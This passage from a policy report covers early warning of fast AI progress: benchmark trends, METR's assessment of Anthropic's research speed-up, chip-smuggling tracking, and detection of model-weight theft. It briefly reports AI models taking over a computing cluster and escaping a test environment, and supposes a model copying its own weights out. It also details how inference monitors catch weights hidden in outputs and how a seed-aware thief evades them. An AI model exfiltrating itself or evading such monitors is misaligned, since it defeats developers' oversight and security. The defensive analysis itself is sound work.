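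TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, where models still trail people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had already compared. Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

TasteVal also has a more basic drawback as an early warning for government: its trend line lags behind the models companies are using internally, because Jaffe and Sherburn dated each model by its public release. A developer could fix this by running the test on its unreleased models and sharing the results with the government.

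### Composite indexes and the Mythos jump

An index combines many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and noted that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

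The result depends on which companies' models the index includes. Mythos broke the trend line for Anthropic's models, but Ramez Naam attributed this to Anthropic catching up, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. In his analysis, Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, and the frontier as a whole had not sped up. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. IFP notes that in August 2026 Epoch AI's own benchmarking still showed no recent acceleration.

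A general index can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them test how well a model can build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend. A planner who had extended the trend line in early April would have expected a model that good around November. If hospitals and utilities had needed six months to prepare, starting in May would have seemed early enough, but a model that good already existed in April.

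Epoch AI found the evidence much less clear on whether Mythos was better at finding flaws in the first place, and an attacker needs both skills. In AISI's tests, Mythos continued the existing trend of improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, but did significantly better on simulated attacks with many steps. An agency that relied on the puzzles alone could have missed most of the jump.

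### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at an AI company's research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team could not freely use unreleased models or internal systems.

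METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3.

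The baseline is already fast because it starts around the time Epoch AI's index sped up in 2024. METR was therefore measuring a second acceleration.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen steady progress with a single step up at Mythos.

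METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for AI progress to double in speed. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both people and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, labour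 counts only by its square root, so a threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra's rough estimate is that AI makes each researcher about ten times as fast, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

Both figures are uncertain. The first depends on assumptions that nobody has tested at this scale, and METR had already found Anthropic's staff survey unreliable as evidence. Still, the calculation shows how a tenfold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in capabilities can both be true. An official who hears only one of them could badly misjudge how fast the models are improving.

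Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", METR wrote. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other developers. Federal officials also see only the public version unless Anthropic gives them more.

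Such gaps can hide how close a company is to a safety threshold, as an earlier report shows. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that the company observes or expects to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

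METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It was published on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

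### How old the numbers are on arrival

Sixteen weeks is a long time if abilities are growing quickly. Suppose an ability doubles every three months, as the compute multiplier on TasteVal has done, and a company sends the government a quarterly report one month after the quarter ends. The measurements in the report are then one to four months old, and the ability has since grown by a factor of 1.3 (2^(1/3)) to 2.5 (2^(4/3)).

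Officials then have to use that report for three months, until the next one comes. By then its contents are four to seven months old, and the ability has grown by a factor of 2.5 to 5. A monthly report that arrived a week after the month ended would be much better. Its oldest figures would understate the ability by a factor of about 1.3 on arrival.

At the pace of TasteVal's final scores, which double every 14.6 months, a quarterly report would be good enough, because its oldest figures would be only about 20% too low when it arrived. How often companies should report therefore depends on which of the two trends better describes the danger, and the evidence so far doesn't settle that. Both trends also assume smooth growth, and a sudden jump would be harder to catch in time. If a company trains a model like Mythos the week after it files, the next quarterly report is almost three months away.

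Companies can share information faster than this when they want to. Anthropic published its 26% estimate for August on September 17, and METR published its assessment a week after finishing work at the company.

### What companies should disclose

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP, the Institute for Progress, responded with 23 policy proposals and began with disclosure. It wants the public and policymakers to have five kinds of information:

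- general AI capabilities, including how internal models do on long and messy tasks, and what drives progress
- abilities that matter for AI research, such as coding, choosing hypotheses and managing a team's work
- each company's own automation, including how often people review the AI's work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones
- how companies manage the risks, and what has gone wrong
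- the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require AI companies to disclose their risk management, incidents and documents on model behaviour. It opposes legally requiring companies to publish the technical information, and instead wants employees and industry bodies to press for publication. Companies could therefore still choose whether to publish the indicators most likely to reveal an acceleration. IFP also wants the Commerce Department's testing centre to station staff inside the companies, which could let the government see internal models without publication.

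The main objection is that disclosure would help competitors, including Chinese ones. IFP replies that leading US and Chinese companies probably already understand most of the industry-wide technical measures. It notes that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. It argues that the public interest in disclosing figures about a single company's automation outweighs the commercial cost. It makes an exception for some details of new breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies don't know about.

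This works better for some items than for others. Knowing that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research is of little use to a rival. But IFP also asks each company to report how much of its progress came from different training stages, better algorithms and better data. A competitor could use that breakdown to decide where to invest, and it overlaps with what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

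Giving the sensitive part only to the government would answer much of the objection, and IFP accepts this for some information, but it would also create another copy that a spy could steal. Another option is to let outsiders see the evidence and publish only their judgement, as METR did. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The terms of these assessments will matter. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment was meant to include a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

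## Tracking chips, data centres and foreign AI models

Most of what officials know about progress inside an American AI company comes from the company itself, and Chinese developers have even less reason to share their internal measurements. Computing power is an indirect sign of progress that officials can look for without a developer's consent. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, and somebody has to buy, ship, house and power them.

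### Training compute and its margin of error

Developers have made models more capable partly by using more computation to train them. The total for one training run, its training compute, is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × duration

Speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can theoretically perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, which is always below 100% because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail.

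A real shipment can serve as an example. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under US investigation, imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg reported and News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026) cites. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If somebody ran all of these chips on one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total would be:

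17,544 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. If utilisation had been below about 29%, the same run would have fallen below the threshold.

An official can get the number of chips from trade records and their peak speed from Nvidia's data sheet, but has to guess their utilisation and the length of the training run. If utilisation could be between 10% and 50%, the estimate runs from 3.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a fivefold range. If the run could also have lasted between 45 and 180 days, the range becomes twentyfold. Both ranges assume that the chips were used to train a single model, but their owner might have rented them out in small lots to a hundred customers or left them in storage.

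Compute is therefore more useful for ruling out large training runs than for measuring progress. A developer with 500 of these chips could not get near 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, however well it used them.

### Where officials can get the numbers

Export licences are the main compulsory source of information on chip exports. Applications show officials how many chips a supplier plans to export before any leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences and can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, which makes American suppliers apply for a licence before selling to it. By December 2025 the government was letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

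The export rules take effect mainly at sale and shipment. They rely on buyers to declare who will use the chips and where, and smugglers don't apply for licences. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, so the declared buyer may be several steps from the real user. Officials can inspect a site (an "end-use check"), but abroad they generally need the host government's help. At Megaspeed, they did the check at least five months after opening their inquiry.

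Location verification could be much faster. A server at a known site sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs its reply with a key built into the hardware, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. A chip that does not reply could have been smuggled or unplugged.

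The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. Officials have not listed a location check among the steps they took against Megaspeed.

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. In December 2025, American rules still allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese customers for use outside China, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia sees these rentals as a way to preserve American leadership, while some security officials and politicians call them a loophole. Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator, reports that Megaspeed leased capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

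A customer-identification rule would make cloud providers check who their customers are and report large training runs, which could warn officials as a run begins. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but had not finalized it by the end of 2025. The proposal covered American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, so it probably would not have applied to a Singaporean company renting out its own servers.

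Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. The 17,544 GB300 chips would need very roughly 33 megawatts before cooling, enough to require a substantial electrical connection. Commercial satellites can photograph a site again within days. The images may give warning well before training starts, because a large data centre can take a year or more to build. But they can't show which chips are in the racks or whether the chips are in use. Electricity bills would help show whether they are in use, since working chips draw far more power than idle ones, but foreign utilities have no duty to share their bills with the US government.

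Spying could reveal what the other methods miss. An intercepted message about a delayed training run might reveal the run's duration, its chip utilisation and the purpose of the model. American intelligence agencies already have the authority to collect against foreign companies, though outsiders cannot tell how quickly they learn of a new model. IFP wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to form a joint team on Chinese technology, with shared computer systems and leadership. The agencies would target laboratory executives, chip companies and the laboratories' IT contractors, and analysts would see all the raw intercepts and agents' reports on them. IFP wants the White House to order this in a classified memorandum, so the public may not find out whether it has.

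### What happened at Megaspeed

Megaspeed was the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until 7Road spun it off in 2023, five months after the United States first restricted AI chip sales to China. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. More than half were Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China.

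Some of the supply allegedly came through Aivres, an American company with a blacklisted Chinese parent. Tom's Hardware, summarising a New York Times investigation from October 2025, noted that Aivres could lawfully buy Nvidia's products and resell them within the export rules. Megaspeed then allegedly sent the hardware to sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese customers could use it remotely or someone could ship it on to China. Remote use could have been legal, while shipment to China would not have been. The import records would look the same in either case.

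The public dates show only roughly when the diversion began. Megaspeed started buying in 2023. In 2024 the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips and opened an investigation, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). If those suspicions were right, the diversion began no later than 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

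The two departments credit "proactive monitoring" for the discovery but do not describe the suspicious activity. The clearest public clue is that Megaspeed's imports did not fit the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, which US officials noticed, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither the import total nor the list of data centres would have looked odd alone.

Site visits produced weaker evidence. Newsio reports that Nvidia told CNBC in October 2025 that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites again that week, found "a small commercial cloud" and saw no reason to believe anyone had diverted chips. Crypto News Navigator reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, although customs data implied that more than 68,000 had arrived. The rest might have been in storage or at sites the teams did not visit, but Nvidia's description still seems inconsistent with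 Megaspeed being its largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

Prosecutors have since described how smugglers could pass inspections. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges on December 8, 2026, against Shuwei Shao, who heads an electronics company with links to Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that Shao conspired with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang to divert servers to China for Megaspeed and others. The scheme allegedly involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and non-working replicas were allegedly kept for inspectors after the real machines had left, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty after his arrest in March, Fortune (2026) reported. Megaspeed told the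 Associated Press in November that its business was legitimate.

An inspector who counts cabinets will count the replicas too. A location check would expose them, because an empty case has no chip to sign the reply. Inspectors could also ask the owner to run a test program while they watch.

The sums involved could buy enough chips to make an estimate of Chinese computing power wrong. At about $34,000 a chip, the average price in Megaspeed's customs records, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 chips, or fewer if it also had to cover the rest of each server. Even at half the GB300's speed, 74,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation could perform nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

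Officials took years to act on their suspicions about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection and roughly two to three years after opening its investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule covers seven companies in three countries and cites a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any took place. The rule subjects future licence applications to a presumption of denial. Officials could presumably have judged the risk much earlier, since doing so requires less evidence than a criminal charge.

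Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay in restricting Megaspeed. He said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all favoured restrictions, and that Treasury had wanted them "for months", but only Commerce could impose them, according to *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Commerce may have had a reason to wait. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Commerce suspended its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and a public blacklisting can alert suspects, who may then destroy evidence.

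Waiting had a drawback, however, because Megaspeed received the 17,544 GB300 chips in the trade records before it was blacklisted. They arrived five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company, and the records do not show who supplied them. Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had later allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Journalists had reported a new batch of Blackwell imports by December 2025, about a month after it arrived, so officials could have known about it almost a year before the blacklisting.

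Investigators have caught other smugglers sooner. In one case that Fortune describes, 400 older A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, but law enforcement stopped two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. That count is weak evidence of how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

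### Testing Chinese models

A developer's chips indicate what it could train, and officials can test the finished model to learn what it actually trained. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so the Commerce Department's testing centre can download and test those models without an agreement or the developer's help.

In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited two of these evaluations, one of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. For the first, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

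The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safeguards, its most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. These figures measure how easily people can misuse or hijack a model. The hacking and software scores are more useful for judging Chinese progress.

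Planners also need to estimate how many months a gap in scores represents. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino put China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier. In an August 2026 letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Ro Khanna suggested that the best Chinese models might be only three to six months behind.

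The difference between these estimates matters for planning defences. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, on April 7, 2026. A lag of three to six months would put a Chinese equivalent between early July and early October, and a lag of seven to eight months would put it between early November and early December. A hospital network that planned for the longer lag could have been up to five months late. Both estimates concern general ability, though, and the lag in hacking could be shorter or longer. Testers of public models also can't see what either country's companies are using internally.

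CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, the same month it was released. They found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". That is fast for a government evaluation, but the public already had access to the model, so the finding could help defenders prepare but not keep the model out of attackers' hands. In August, Khanna wrote, the model escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet.

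The assessment appeared despite the June halt on public reports. Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it, in the AI Action Plan, to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, to publish the results. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. When such results aren't published, businesses lose information that would help them choose a model. Regular, comparable hacking scores matter more for early warning, and a preliminary assessment of one model is a poor substitute for them.

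### Warning signs with responses attached

Military intelligence analysts have long used "indicators and warning" to anticipate attacks. They decide in advance which visible signs would come before an invasion, such as cancelled leave or fuel moving towards a border, and then watch for them. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to do something similar for AI, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. The office would choose observable measures that show when frontier capabilities are approaching a dangerous level, and the National Security Council would help choose a response to each. The two responses given as examples in the memo are stronger export controls and more investment in automated defence.

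The memo also calls for a dedicated group to track foreign computing infrastructure, model capabilities, research plans, the movement of skilled staff and official AI strategy. Intelligence agencies would contribute classified information, and CAISI would contribute test results and reports from industry. Rosen and Covino leave the measures and thresholds for officials to choose. A hypothetical rule might require CISA to brief every large utility within a week if a Chinese model completes a simulated attack on a power company. Another might require Commerce to decide within 60 days whether to blacklist a company whose chip imports exceed twice what its known data centres can hold.

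A rule like the second could have helped with Megaspeed, where officials had grounds for suspicion early on but took much longer to decide what to do. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months, so the 17 months between the inspection and the blacklisting would cover more than four doublings. If the departments had agreed on a trigger in advance, they would have debated part of their response before the case arose. They could still have ignored the trigger, since one set by one administration does not bind officials who dislike the result. Importers could also learn to stay just under a known ratio, and the rule might flag an honest company that has chips in a warehouse.

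The threshold in Executive Order 14409 cannot fill this role, because it is no help with a foreign laboratory that submits nothing.

Better training methods create a deeper problem for any indicator based on chips, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halve it every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer that now needs 17,544 chips for 90 days could, after two years, train an equally capable model in the same time with about 2,200. An alarm set for the original cluster would miss the smaller one unless officials lowered the threshold every few months, and each reduction would make more ordinary data centres set it off.

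The problem appears to be real. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent speedup at Anthropic, so an official watching only Anthropic's chips could have missed it. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers needs less computing to catch up.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. If they divided the 17,544 chips equally among eight buildings, each building would need about 4 megawatts, which is much harder to spot in satellite pictures than 33 megawatts in one. But the sites have to exchange updates over slower connections, which tends to reduce utilisation. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30%, a 90-day run would take 120 days, giving officials another month to find it. Counting chips when they are sold avoids the problem of scattered sites, as long as the chips go where the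 buyer said they would.

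## Detecting the theft of model weights while it happens

A foreign developer without enough chips to train a frontier model could instead steal a finished one and run it, which takes far less computing than training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

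Nobody can take back a complete copy of a model's weights, so a company has to notice the theft while the files are still leaving its network. How long it has depends on the thief's route, the size of the files and the speed of the connection.

### How weights can leave

After interviewing more than 30 specialists, RAND listed 38 methods of attack. Most of them use one of four routes:

- **Outside intrusion:** hackers exploit a software flaw or log in with an employee's stolen password.
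- **Insiders:** an employee copies the files for money, under blackmail, or because a foreign service placed them in the job.
- **Suppliers:** an attacker gets in through software, equipment or services that the company buys.
- **Physical access:** someone reaches the servers or plants a device near them.

Securing one route to the weights well does not secure the others. RAND judged that eight of the methods were feasible for capable states but not for criminals or ordinary insiders.

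An AI model could also act as an insider. If it gained as much control as the OpenAI models that took over one of the company's computing clusters in July 2026, it might be able to copy its own weights out.

RAND points to one or two irreversible leaks of frontier models. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. People know about these leaks because the models turned up in public. A foreign intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years.

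### Five levels of security

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Logs that nobody can edit; a response team on call day and night |
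| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automatic alerts on unusual traffic; decoy files; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outbound data; staged theft attempts |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights; supervised access for everyone |

In 2024, RAND thought that no company could reach SL5 yet and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from the AI companies, is now trying to make it possible. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), plans for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028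 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That may be late, since the draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to do that by 2028.

Outside assessments put the companies well short of that. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the five levels from weights to technical know-how, says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Rosen and Covino wrote in spring 2026 that most frontier companies were vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If they are right about the criminals, those companies fall short of SL3.

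Companies' labels can confuse the comparison. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3", which it activated in May 2025, comes from the company's own scale and also covers safeguards against misuse.

### Logs, decoys and insider programmes

The basic detection tool is an access log, which records who or what opened the weight files, and when. Monitoring software learns the normal pattern and alerts the security team to anything unusual, such as a jump in outgoing data or a connection that stays open too long. At SL4, every exchange with the protected servers must match one of a few well-understood activities, and anything else raises an alert.

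Logs cover only the copies a company knows about. If a researcher puts the weights on a less protected server for an experiment, a thief can steal that copy instead. RAND wants companies at SL2 and above to prevent such copies or search for them regularly. An intruder who uses an employee's password during working hours may also look normal in the logs.

Too many alerts are also a problem. If a system records a million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, the security team would have to pick out any real theft from among 100 false alarms a day.

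Decoys produce far fewer false alarms. A company can put a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use, so almost anyone who opens it is an intruder. But a decoy works only if the thief opens it, and an insider who knows where the real files are can ignore it. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they are ineffective.

An insider-threat programme covers people as well as files. It includes background checks, repeated screening of staff with access to the weights, and training in how to report a colleague's suspicious behaviour. In almost 40% of the convicted employee theft cases in a Defense Department report that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure leaves out thieves who were never convicted, and they may have been better at hiding what they were doing.

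Companies can make theft easier to detect by giving fewer people access to the weights. At SL3, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to copy the weights and no more than 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. Some of its experts wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

### How much time an outbound limit buys

Model weights are large, which helps the defender. The time a thief needs is:

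copying time = file size in bits ÷ (speed of each route × number of routes)

A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second. If the company limits the connection to 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

But the thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each number in a model with 16 bits, but a version with 4 bits per number still works fairly well and takes up a quarter of the space. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the full file. The thief may also be able to send the data out by several routes.

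| What the thief copies | One route, 100 megabits a second | One route, 1 megabit a second | Four routes, 1 megabit a second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 93 days | 23 days |
| 4-bit version, 250 GB | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| A tenth of the full size, 100 GB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |

Sending a smaller file out over four routes cuts the time needed for the theft from 93 days to just over two. A security team that needs a week to notice a leak would stop the 93-day theft with months to spare, but would be too late to stop the shorter one.

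Limiting the total data that can leave by all routes combined means a thief gains nothing by using several. At SL4, RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second. At that rate, stealing the full file would take 20 years, and stealing a copy a tenth of the size would take two. The limit has to be in the hardware, for example in a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit.

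Quotas for individuals are easier to evade. One of RAND's examples for SL3 would allow each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or 5 months for the 4-bit version. The full quotas would allow output equal to 60% of the model's size in a year, although RAND also suggests a total of less than 1% for this kind of access.

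Some of the specialists thought output limits in general were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues favour them because a hardware limit slows a thief even if nobody detects the theft. Their draft would put the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside one building, and anything too large for the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. They concede that this could make training one model across several sites impractical. A thief could also steal the drives in transit.

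Such tight limits don't suit servers that answer the public. A popular service might send out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, 20 times what the SL4 limit would allow in a year. A thief who controlled one of its servers could hide the weights in the answers.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. When two tokens are about equally likely, a thief who controls the server could choose between them to send a 0 or a 1. The answer would still read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the hidden data.

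Inference verification is one way to detect model weights being smuggled out in a model's answers. The company records each prompt, answer and random seed, and a separate trusted server works out which tokens the model should have chosen. Tokens that don't match may contain stolen data. But chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so tokens can also differ when nothing is being stolen.

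*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data a thief could hide within those normal differences. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, it puts the limit at less than 0.5% of the information sent. If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

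Verification also takes fairly little computing. The trusted server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, which typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing them one by one. The company can also check only a random sample of answers. If a check takes a quarter as much computing as writing the answer, checking 4% of answers raises the company's computing bill by about 1%.

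False alarms are harder to assess, because Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as less than 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The method judges each token separately, so if errors are independent, it would wrongly flag at least one token in about 5% of honest 500-token answers at a rate of 0.01%, and in more than 99% of them at 1%.

A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested a rule under which the company raises the alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. On all four models, the rule raised a false alarm on every series of honest answers and missed every theft by an attacker who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results across answers, so the study tested one possible way to use their method.

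Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a monitor that accumulates evidence over many answers. Wherever a token doesn't match, the monitor measures how close the choice was, because rounding can easily change the choice between two nearly tied tokens but rarely changes a clear-cut one. The monitor's score starts at 1, rises when suspicious answers become more common than in honest traffic, and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1% however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts, model and software remain like those the company used to calibrate it.

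The monitor flagged a thief who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 simulated series for each model, typically after 6 to 14 answers. By then, the thief would have extracted roughly 100 bytes or less. The monitor never flagged honest answers.

A thief who knows the seed can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. The table shows how often the monitor caught this kind of theft within 250 answers. The slowest leaks carried about 0.01 bits per token and the fastest 0.03 to 0.05.

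| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

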